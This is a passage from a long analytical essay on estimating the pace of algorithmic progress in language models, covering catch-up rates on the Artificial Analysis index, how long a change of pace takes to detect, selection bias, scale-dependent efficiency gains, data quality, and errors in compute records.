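In the comments on Scher's post, a critic argued that the result was largely due to two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Both had a reputation for making up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Other developers can easily match such a model with much less compute, so a trend line that starts from one will be steep even if the best methods have barely improved. The critic suggested estimating catch-up to Grok or Llama separately from catch-up to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

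Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted figure fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Llama 3.1-405B was on the frontier only at level 25, and even there another model had more influence on the estimate. Removing Grok 3 lowered the level-45 rate from about 30,000 to 3,300, still far too fast to be believable as a general rate. With both models removed, the rates for levels 30 to 40 were 16 to 26 times a year.

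The critic accepted that the original charge was wrong, but thought the fall from 57 to 44 was large for two data points. He or she suspected that Grok 3 alone was responsible. The arithmetic supports this, because with Scher's weights the change at level 45 accounts for the entire fall. The halving time, though, only changes from 2.1 months to 2.2.

The two also discussed OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model missing from the data because Scher had no good estimate of its compute. It probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. If o1 had been included, Grok 3 might never have been on the frontier, and the level-45 line would have been less steep.

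The critic's more lasting objection was that the results vary too widely and depend too much on choices that shouldn't matter. Scher replied that the exact number is uncertain but that the rates are generally well above the threefold progress he had previously believed in. Eleven of the twelve lines are above threefold, but they are not independent evidence, because a model that reaches level 45 also counts at every lower level. The lines for levels 30 to 50 all end on 10 September 2025, probably with the same model.

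Comparing two well-documented models gives some support for fast progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with one-eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 47 a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and produced about seven times as much text on the index's tests, so some of its advantage came from extra compute at the time of use.

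### When the median moves too

One extreme line can't move the median far, but a single model can be the starting point of several lines, so adding one can move the median more. When Scher added the models with less certain compute estimates, the median rose from 16 to 70, while the weighted figure fell only from 57 to 55.

Most of the added models made little difference. The exception was xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which became the first model at levels 50, 55, 60 and 65. More efficient models followed within weeks, so the rates at those levels came out absurdly high, ranging from about 10⁸ to more than 10¹⁶ times a year. Scher's weighted average excludes these levels, but the median gives every line equal weight, so four new lines at the fast end shifted it. The median of the nine weighted levels would have been about 17.

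Ho uses the same model to show how such numbers arise. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. That is an implausible rate of algorithmic progress for the summer of 2025. The two companies had been using different methods all along, and a line through their two models counts the difference between those methods as a month of progress.

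### The choice of level

The choice of level can matter as much as the choice of models. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated halving times at three levels between their easiest and hardest targets:

| Accuracy | Halving time (months) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

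The rate changes slowly up to 84% and then rises very sharply. The best classifiers trained without extra data reached about 87% at the time. The last row is just above that level, where the ratio between old and new methods is no longer informative.

Language models show no such clear pattern. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 comparisons, the Megatron-LM and GPT-2 targets gave very different halving times (14.9 and 5.9 months), even though they covered almost the same losses (2.87 to 3.06 and 2.79 to 2.93). The much harder Gopher target gave a result close to GPT-2's. Target difficulty can hardly explain these differences, so they probably depend on which few models happened to fall inside each range.

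Scher's estimate also varies widely by level, rising from 9× a year at level 20 to 210× at level 25, then falling to 17× at level 30. GPT-4 scored 21.5, so the level-20 line starts with it in March 2023. That score is too low for level 25, where the line starts 16 months later with Llama 3.1-405B.

A tenth of a point in one model's score can change the estimate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 49.9 and missed level 50, although the index's website rounded its score to 50. In the version of the analysis with all compute estimates, level 50 therefore started with Grok 4 in July and produced the rate above 10¹⁶. With the rounded score, the level would have started more than four months earlier, with a model that outsiders think used much less compute than Grok 3.

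### A forecast for September 2026

Scher and the critic both made predictions that could be checked against later models. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, with a recorded score of 65.9 and an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each predicted how little compute a model would need to score 65 a year later.

| Forecaster | Least compute (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Reduction in a year |
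|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
| The critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold (4 to 63) |

For scale, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The forecasts are close, and almost any result would have been compatible with both. The critic's interval just excluded a threefold reduction and just included a 60-fold one. He also expected the index to overstate what he regarded as true catch-up progress, so a fast result would not have settled the disagreement.

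There appears to be no published result, and the index can no longer provide one directly because Artificial Analysis changed its scale. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, replaced several tests that leading models had mastered, and VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. By 6 August the leader, Claude Opus 5, had reached 63 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so no model had scored 65 on that scale.

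Artificial Analysis released two more versions before the forecast date. The first, on 4 September, removed GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, because models had saturated it. The second, version 4.3, came three days later, about three weeks before the forecast date. Version 5, released on 27 October, changed most of the tests again, and the top model scored 58 on it.

The scores for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp show how far the scale moved, since the model hadn't changed. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page, which copies data from Artificial Analysis, gives it 32.9, apparently from version 4.0. LLMBase, which also copies the data, gives it 25.4.

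DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's original score is also in doubt. The ten benchmark results LLMBase lists for it average 57.1, not 65.9. Artificial Analysis may have revised some results, or the forecast may have used another model's score. If 57.1 is right, the model never reached level 65, and matching it would be easier than reaching the score in the forecast. The mistake would not affect Scher's weighted figure, which excludes the levels above 45.

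A scale designed for long comparisons would avoid some of these problems. Artificial Analysis launched one alongside version 5, the Progress Index, which it describes as a consistent scale for models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index serves the same purpose, and Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, switched to it in November 2026 because version 5 had rescored only the newest models. Globaia notes that scores on Epoch AI's index can also shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits it. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 3-point shift equals two and a half months of progress at the frontier, which is longer than the entire record for Scher's newest levels.

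DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144 on that index. According to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page, it ranked 10th of 142 tracked models at its release and now ranks 100th of 242, so about 90 newer models rank above it. Some of them may well have used less than a tenth of its training compute. To settle the forecast, someone would have to estimate the training compute of the smallest ones, and a twofold error in the lowest estimate would change the answer by the same factor.

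## How long a change of pace takes to show

One new model can shift an estimate of algorithmic progress even if the pace hasn't changed. A real change in pace can also take a year or more to show clearly, because models released at the same time differ so much in efficiency. The delay depends on the size of the change, the scatter among models and the number of new releases, and a short calculation gives a rough figure.

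### The waiting time

Suppose researchers know the old trend exactly and the pace changes on a known date. Let t be the number of years since that date, and let d be a new model's efficiency relative to the old trend, in orders of magnitude (powers of ten). A model on the old trend has d = 0, and one that needs a tenth of the compute implied by the trend has d = 1. If the new pace differs from the old one by Δ orders of magnitude per year, the average new model has d = Δt. Individual models scatter around this average with standard deviation σ.

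Least squares gives the estimate

Δ̂ = Σtᵢdᵢ / Σtᵢ²

which has a variance of σ²/Σtᵢ². If developers release n models a year, evenly spaced, then after T years Σtᵢ² is about n∫₀ᵀ t² dt = nT³/3. The standard error of the estimate is therefore σ√(3/(nT³)). The change becomes detectable when it is z times as large as this standard error, which happens after

T = (3z²σ²/(nΔ²))^(1/3)

years. With z = 2.8, a test that raises false alarms 5% of the time has an 80% chance of detecting a real change. T appears as a cube because waiting helps in two ways: more models come out, and the later ones lie further from the old trend.

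The formula also assumes that the new trend starts where the old one ended. If new methods bring a one-off jump in efficiency, researchers have to estimate the starting level too, and they can estimate the slope only by comparing the new models with one another. The relevant sum is then Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ≈ nT³/12, where t̄ is the models' average date. The 3 in the formula becomes 12, so the wait is 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, times as long.

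Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, consider a more idealised case, in which an observer sees every new research idea arrive and must decide whether ideas are coming at a steady or an accelerating rate. If each idea raises the logarithm of the rate by ℓ, the number of ideas the observer needs is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), the same power as for Δ above. Their calculation suggests that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate needs 1.59 times as many ideas, though they haven't proved this. Real observers see only published models and papers, so they will probably do worse.

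### From 3 to 10 times a year

If the annual efficiency factor rises from 3 to 10, for example, then Δ = log₁₀(10/3) = 0.52. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so the scatter is σ = log₁₀(41)/2.56 = 0.63. This is a factor of 4.3, or more than a year of progress at the old pace.

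The number of models depends on which ones count. The same study includes 122 models from major developers over two and a half years, or about 50 a year. Models that set a record are much rarer. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models released between September 2024 and June 2026 that had the highest score on its capability index when they came out, or about 8 a year.

The table gives the wait in months for these two cases and for several sizes of change.

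| Change in annual factor | 50 models a year, known start | 8 models a year, known start | 50 models a year, unknown start | 8 models a year, unknown start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 27 | 51 | 44 | 80 |
| 3 to 6 | 15 | 28 | 24 | 45 |
| 3 to 10 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 31 |
| 3 to 30 | 7 | 13 | 11 | 20 |

If the yearly gain in efficiency rose from 3 times to 10 times, the change would therefore take between 11 and 31 months to show. If it took 11 months, models would by then be 2.9 times as efficient as the old trend implied, and if it took 31, they would be 22 times as efficient. Data up to December 2026 could reveal such a rise only if it began before late January 2026 in the fastest case, or by about May 2024 in the slowest.

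The wait is hard to shorten because it falls only with the cube root of the number of models. Doubling the number of models would cut the wait by only 21%, and halving the wait would take eight times as many models. Halving the scatter would cut the wait by 37%, as much as quadrupling the number of models. Tadepalli calls better data on the efficiency of frontier models essential, and accurate compute figures for existing models could help more than adding many poorly documented ones. Some scatter would remain, because some models really are more efficient than others.

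Most of the assumptions behind these figures are favourable, so the real wait is probably longer:

- **The old rate.** Researchers have to estimate this too. If they have only as long a record from before the change as from after it, the 3 in the formula becomes 24 and the wait doubles, to 21 months with 50 models a year and 39 with 8.
- **The date of the change.** Researchers who don't know it have to try many dates, and one of them may look like a break by chance. They need a stricter test, and raising z from 2.8 to 3.8, for example, would lengthen the wait by 23%. Checking again after every new model creates the same problem.
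- **The scatter.** On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the gap between the same percentiles is 186-fold instead of 41-fold. This raises σ to 0.89 and the wait by about a quarter. Both figures also leave out lasting differences between developers, which researchers can't always estimate.
- **Independence.** Models that share data or methods tend to have similar errors.

The last problem also arises in environmental science. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) shows that the number of years of data needed to detect a trend depends on both the size of the errors and the correlation between successive errors. If the 50 models came in groups of three, with the correlation of 0.45 that the 2024 regression found within papers, they would provide as much information as about 26 independent models. A change of pace would then take 13 months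 to show instead of 11.

### Splitting the data by year

Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace in their 2024 regression on text prediction by adding a variable equal to 0 for models published before a chosen year and 1 for the rest. This allowed the halving time to differ between the two periods. They repeated the test for every year from 2016 to 2020.

The median halving time was shorter after every cutoff, but only the split at 2017 produced a marked difference. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they called their approach "statistically under-powered", meaning it could easily miss a smaller one.

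The 2017 result is hard to interpret. A real acceleration is plausible because the transformer appeared that year. But the data before 2017 are sparse, and testing five dates instead of one makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

The test was weak, judging by the waiting-time formula. The regression typically misses a model's loss by 0.22, while a year of algorithmic progress lowers the loss by about 0.1, and there were about 19 models a year. At these values, a doubling of the pace would take about three and a half years to detect if the old rate were estimated from an equally long record. Under the same assumption, a 50% increase would take about five and a half years, nearly half the data window. Both estimates are too short because they ignore the correlation between compute and date.

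More data would let such a test detect smaller changes, but Li and colleagues show that no test on a fixed number of observations can reliably detect every acceleration, however small.

### Simulated accelerations

In *Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their capability index would reveal an acceleration. They simulated successive models whose capability rose steadily until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and faster after it. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they used their method to estimate its capability from those scores. They then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates, letting the data determine where the bend fell, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

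With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within 2 to 3 months. This is faster than the 11 to 31 months above, mainly because the simulated data are much cleaner. The paper's example settings have 60 models a year and a scatter of 0.05 capability units, and a doubling adds about 0.55 units a year. The scatter is about a tenth of what a doubling adds in a year, while in the efficiency example it is larger than that amount. With the simulation's settings, the waiting-time formula also gives 2 to 3 months.

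The effect of noise also matches the formula. When Ho and colleagues made the noise eight times as large, detection took 4.1 times as long on average, close to the predicted 8^(2/3), or 4. The formula also predicts that an eightfold acceleration will show in about a quarter of the time a doubling takes, but in the simulations it took nearly as long as a doubling.

The method is fast but produces many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. The waiting-time formula assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ho and colleagues describe their method as a way to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that more principled statistical methods could reduce the false alarms.

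The simulation may also have made the acceleration too easy to detect. The printed equation for the simulated capabilities adds noise only before the acceleration. If the code did the same, the new trend would have been unrealistically clear.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues found the April 2024 bend in the capability trend by running the same method on real models. Growth was 1.95 times as fast after the bend, just below their twofold threshold, so their method would not have flagged it as an acceleration. If they used the same threshold in the simulations, steady progress would produce a ratio of 1.95 or more at least as often as it produced a false alarm. The bend alone is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration. They published it in late 2025, more than a year and a half after it occurred.

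Other analyses support a real change but disagree about its date and size. Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 and estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, though it warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The estimate is not independent confirmation, because the index uses the *Rosetta Stone* method and much of the same data.

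The second measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a person would need. Epoch AI found that growth in this measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024, six months after the April break in its index. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If they caused the acceleration, the April date is too early.

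The evidence for a faster pace grew between METR's 2025 and 2026 reports. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated in 2025 that the time horizon doubled every 7 months. It noted that the pace might have sped up in 2024, but only six models supported that possibility. The 2026 update had more models and harder tasks, and the essay puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months. That is twice the old pace, a much larger change than the 40% Epoch AI found on the same benchmark. One reader pointed out that the acceleration looks less lasting if models must succeed 80% of the time.

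Epoch AI made a more careful comparison in its April 2026 report, which covers the capability index, the time horizon, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then tested their predictions for the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. This makes a flexible curve less likely to rank best just because it fits chance variations in old data.

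On the three measures that showed an acceleration (all but WeirdML), the best predictions came from fitting two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The conclusion held for four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases of three large developers.

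This is the best evidence of an acceleration, but it came 19 months after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI also divided the models into two groups with hindsight. An observer in late 2024 would have had only a few reasoning models and no way to know that they would follow a separate trend. The finding may not apply to all abilities, because the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. These areas are well suited to reinforcement learning because developers can check answers automatically.

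A short record can also support opposite forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the time horizons and predicts a plateau in the near future unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Because few models are available, it compares the curves on the same data used to fit them. But records on Epoch AI's index kept rising in a straight line through June 2026.

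Another acceleration could now go unnoticed for months. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis gives a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time if the trend continues. For 5 November 2026, the range is 164 to 174 points, a width equivalent to about eight months of progress. If the pace had doubled in June, just after the last model used in the fit, a record exactly on the new trend would not have risen above the range until mid-November. A single record outside the range could also be due to chance.

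### Faster capability growth and compute

None of these tests shows directly that algorithmic progress sped up, because capabilities also improve when developers use more compute. In the *Rosetta Stone* equation, capability growth (G) can rise because algorithms improve faster, because the logarithm of training compute grows faster (a higher g), or because compute has a larger effect (a higher k).

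The size of the 2024 change makes it unlikely that training compute explains all of it. G rose by 0.34 units a year, and k is about 0.168, so g would have had to rise by about 2. If compute had been growing 5-fold a year, it would have had to start growing about 37-fold. A smaller change could still explain part of the acceleration:

| Growth in training compute after April 2024 | Share of the acceleration explained by compute | Implied annual efficiency factor |
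|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year, as before | none | 12 |
| 10-fold a year | about a third | 6 |
| 37-fold a year | all | 1.6, as before |

*METR Time Horizons* argues that models must have become more efficient, because progress sped up while developers' compute costs grew no faster than before. It suggests that reinforcement learning produced large gains while using a small fraction of training compute. Those gains would count as algorithmic progress, but the faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and developers can no longer increase that share so quickly.

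The extra compute that reasoning models use to answer is harder to account for, and any gain from it appears in the equation as better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that developers increased this compute at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning, so the capability data can't separate the two. The same uncertainty applies to METR's estimate, reported by Globaia in November 2026, that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

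To test for a change in efficiency itself, researchers would need each new model's training compute and scores obtained with similar compute per answer. Developers usually keep the compute figures secret, so researchers could have fewer than 8 usable models a year and could have to wait longer than the 19 to 31 months calculated for that number.

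## Errors that waiting does not remove

Adding more models reduces the noise in an estimate of algorithmic progress, but not an error that all the models share. Suppose efficiency really improves 3-fold a year, but a flaw in the method makes the estimate converge on 4-fold. With 100 models, the 95% interval might run from 1.3 to 12 and include the true rate. With 10,000 models and the same scatter, it would run from 3.6 to 4.5 and exclude it. Anyone who waited for the extra data would become more confident in the wrong rate, because the interval would narrow without the error shrinking.

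Selection bias, innovations whose savings depend on scale, and missing records of compute can all cause errors of this kind.

### Developers choose compute knowing their algorithms

The 2024 regression gives every developer the same efficiency at any date, apart from random error. Whitfill finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that in 2025 Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good algorithms. The developer effects in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* support him, ranging from 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft.

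Whitfill's second premise is that such differences are related to how much compute each developer used. Otherwise they would only add noise. Developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train, so the quality of their algorithms influences the decision. The regression includes compute and dates but has no measure of this quality. Its estimate of the effect of compute therefore includes some of the effect of better or worse algorithms.

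Whitfill works this out for a simplified equation with only the data term:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

Here t is time in years, and ε measures how much better a developer uses data than the average developer at that date. The true rate of progress is r = β_year/β. If the regression leaves out ε, its estimate with a very large number of models is

r̂ = r − (r + g)·c/(v + c)

where g is the yearly growth of ln D, v is the variance of ln D around its trend, and c is the covariance between ln D and ε. The number of models doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more of the same kind doesn't help. The correlation between scale and date, which makes estimates noisy, also makes this bias worse, because it makes v small.

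The direction of the error depends on the sign of c. If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, c is positive and the regression underestimates progress. This is plausible because strong data engineering and good algorithms tend to go together. But c could also be negative. Whitfill imagines a case where Anthropic's algorithms are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the leading model with a modest amount of data. If Anthropic cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to use more data, and the regression would overestimate progress.

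The "Secret Sauce" data provide a little evidence of a negative relationship between model size and developer efficiency. Developers whose models are ten times larger have an efficiency factor 6.6 points lower, on a scale where small developers score 1, but the relationship is not statistically significant. The study's developer effects remove the bias from lasting differences between major developers, but not the bias that arises when a developer changes its compute as its methods improve.

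To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill took the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and generated artificial losses for them, using a known progress rate of 45% a year. He did this 1,000 times for each of several correlations between ln D and ε. The table gives his results as halving times, treating the percentages as continuous rates.

| Correlation | Estimated progress per year | Halving time for data |
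|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| 0 | 45% | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

The March 2024 regression gave a halving time for data of 9.2 months. It would give the same result if there were no selection and the estimate was right, or if true progress was half as fast and the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

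### How much of the ninefold gap is selection?

Whitfill also offers a rough estimate of the actual bias. In controlled experiments, researchers train models of different sizes with the same algorithms, so selection can't affect the result. The estimate of β, the effect of more data, is about 0.37 in such experiments and about 0.04 in the regression. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 in β_year/β makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower. The halving time for data would lengthen from 9 months to about 7 years. Whitfill calls this a first pass and adds that the two figures could differ for many reasons besides selection.

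Selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it would also have distorted β_year. By Whitfill's formulas, a selection effect strong enough to lower β from 0.37 to 0.04 would raise the estimate of β_year by about 0.33g. The published β_year is 0.036, so the true value would be negative, meaning that algorithms were getting worse, unless g was below about 0.11. Training datasets would then have grown by less than 12% a year, or roughly threefold over eleven years, but they grew far more than that.

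Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of scales in their data, but the forms of the two equations also matter. The exponent of 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove, while the regression's preferred form drops the irreducible loss E and applies its exponent to the total. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues give for the Chinchilla law, which includes E, total loss falls roughly as C^(−0.055) between 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, close to the C^(−0.05) of the 2024 study. Much of the gap could therefore arise without selection, though this doesn't rule selection out.

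In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho nevertheless calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper and accepts that progress might be as much as nine times slower. He still sees a decent case for progress of "several times per year". Figures from AI companies and studies using different approaches all show rapid progress.

Nearly all the studies rely on models that developers chose to train, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any such study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho also argues from a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute. The newer one does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and Ho estimates from this difference that progress is 2 to 5 times a year.

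Holding compute equal avoids part of the problem, but Ho still has to convert the higher score into compute. He uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. The larger models also had better algorithms, so this relationship probably exaggerates the effect of compute, which would make his estimate too low. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and some of its advantage may come from extra compute when it answers, which would make his estimate too high.

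Whitfill suggests two ways to remove the bias. Researchers could run experiments in which they assign the compute or the algorithms. Or they could look for events that change how much compute developers use without changing the quality of their algorithms. An unexpected delay in a chip delivery might qualify.

### Savings that grow with compute

Experiments of the first kind have revealed a different problem. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers largely replaced, at several small sizes on the same web text. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss it reached at each amount of compute. The loss above the irreducible level fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

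Because the exponents differ, no single number describes how much better the transformer is. Suppose a transformer trained with compute C_T and an LSTM trained with C_L reach the same loss. Then

a·C_T^(−0.093) = b·C_L^(−0.067)

where a and b are constants, and therefore C_L/C_T is proportional to C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C_T^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2½ times larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 6.3 times at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at about 3 × 10¹⁶.

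The other large innovation whose value depends on scale is a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied that they should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla law showed that they should increase parameters and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change makes little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

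Most later changes to the transformer had small effects that did not grow. Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them, including changes to the activation function and the encoding of word order. Tested one at a time, the four changes seemed to give a combined efficiency gain of 3.4-fold, but undoing them all together showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. One possible reason is that newer components work badly with older ones, so removing a single component exaggerates its value. Multiplying the gains from separate tests would then overstate total progress.

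In the ICML version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain extrapolated from the 2024 regression. Close to 90% of the 6,930-fold gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from innovations whose savings grow with compute. A later version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360-fold, which reduces the average pace only from 2.2 to 2.1 times a year.

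Whatever the exact total, the efficiency gain depends heavily on the amount of compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 | experiment |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26 | experiment |
| 10¹⁸ | 155 | extrapolation, with other innovations added |
| 2 × 10²³ | 21,400 | extrapolation, with other innovations added |

The figure for 10¹⁸ FLOP comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which applies Gundlach and colleagues' results to a world in which compute stopped growing. With compute rising as it actually did between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold, a halving time of about 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, a halving time of about 13 months, and nearly all of it would have come from the one-time switch to transformers.

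An old discovery can look like continuing progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same modern transformer with more compute every year. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year. Compared with a simpler transformer, it would stay twice as efficient every year. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore needs a level of compute and a reference algorithm as well as a date. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the 2024 regression gives a reasonable rate for developers who keep scaling up, but overestimates progress for anyone whose compute stays small.

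The main objection is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. As Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs at less than 10¹⁷. The curves have to be extended by at least five orders of magnitude to reach 10²³, and their slopes might change over that range. Ho also finds the implied pace of 2.23 times a year hard to reconcile with his own guess of 10 times a year, though the two don't measure quite the same thing.

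To test how much the result depends on the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, that is about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year, so the yearly pace is much less uncertain than the total. But the test doesn't account for a curve that bends outside the measured range. Researchers also know little about how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap.

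Other evidence suggests that the paper could understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two later studies that both find the gain grows with compute. They disagree widely about its size, with one estimating 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰.

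Data on released models haven't settled whether algorithmic progress depends on scale. In 2024, Ho and colleagues tried equations in which the effect of scale changed over time, and these predicted losses about as well as their preferred one. *Rosetta Stone* had too few starting models at different levels of compute to test for scale dependence. The "Secret Sauce" study found no significant change in the effect of compute between its three periods. A good test would need models trained with old methods at modern scale. Waiting won't produce them, because nobody has a commercial reason to train a giant LSTM.

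### Better data or better algorithms?

Adding more models won't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data either, because the records include how much text a developer used but not how good it was. The estimated saving can still be right, but what it means and whether it will apply elsewhere depend on how much of it came from better data.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data account for most of the recent gains. He notes that Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He thinks this is mainly because Alibaba used more data and chose it to match the abilities that benchmarks measure. He suspects that Llama 2 is better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't test. Millidge relies mostly on his experience in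 the field, but he proposes testing the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

In a similar experiment, Patel and Han (*pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained combinations of published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They then compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy tests.

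| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saving | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model design | 3.7-fold | 1.24 |
| Newer data | 12-fold | 1.51 |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57 |

Better data saved about three times as much compute as better model designs. The two savings overlap, since together they reduced compute only about 15-fold, and fully independent savings would have multiplied to 44-fold. Patel and Han warn that model improvements may matter most at larger scales, where they keep training stable and make it possible to use more compute.

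The choice of tests also affects these results. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and training on code and patents helps little with those. A different set of tests could have favoured the Pile. When developers choose data to suit the popular benchmarks, an estimate based on those benchmarks will overstate progress in general ability.

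Data quality matters less for loss on a fixed text than for benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues explain all but a factor of about 3 of the 22,000-fold gain in loss without counting better data, although their total is uncertain by more than that. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, a small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of GPT-2's training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough guess that better data contributed a factor of 8 to that saving, better learning algorithms 5, cheaper hardware 6, and more efficient use of that hardware 2.5.

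Unlike the benefit of the transformer, the benefit of better data may shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones may benefit more from variety and quantity. Forethought cites research in which filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. The 12-fold compute saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP may therefore be much too high an estimate for a leading model.

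### Compute missing from the records

Errors in the compute records bias the estimated rate only if the errors change over time. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by a factor of two, each model would look half as efficient as it is, but the trend would be correct. In practice, the records have become less accurate, especially for recent models.

Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and two years later a developer matches it using 10²⁴ FLOP in total. True progress is ninefold over the two years, or threefold per year.

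| What the records contain | Recorded compute of the newer model (FLOP) | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| The correct total | 10²⁴ | 3 |
| Twice the true amount | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 |
| Only pretraining, when later training used half the total | 5 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| Only the student's training, when its share of the teacher's was 90% of the total | 10²³ | 9.5 |

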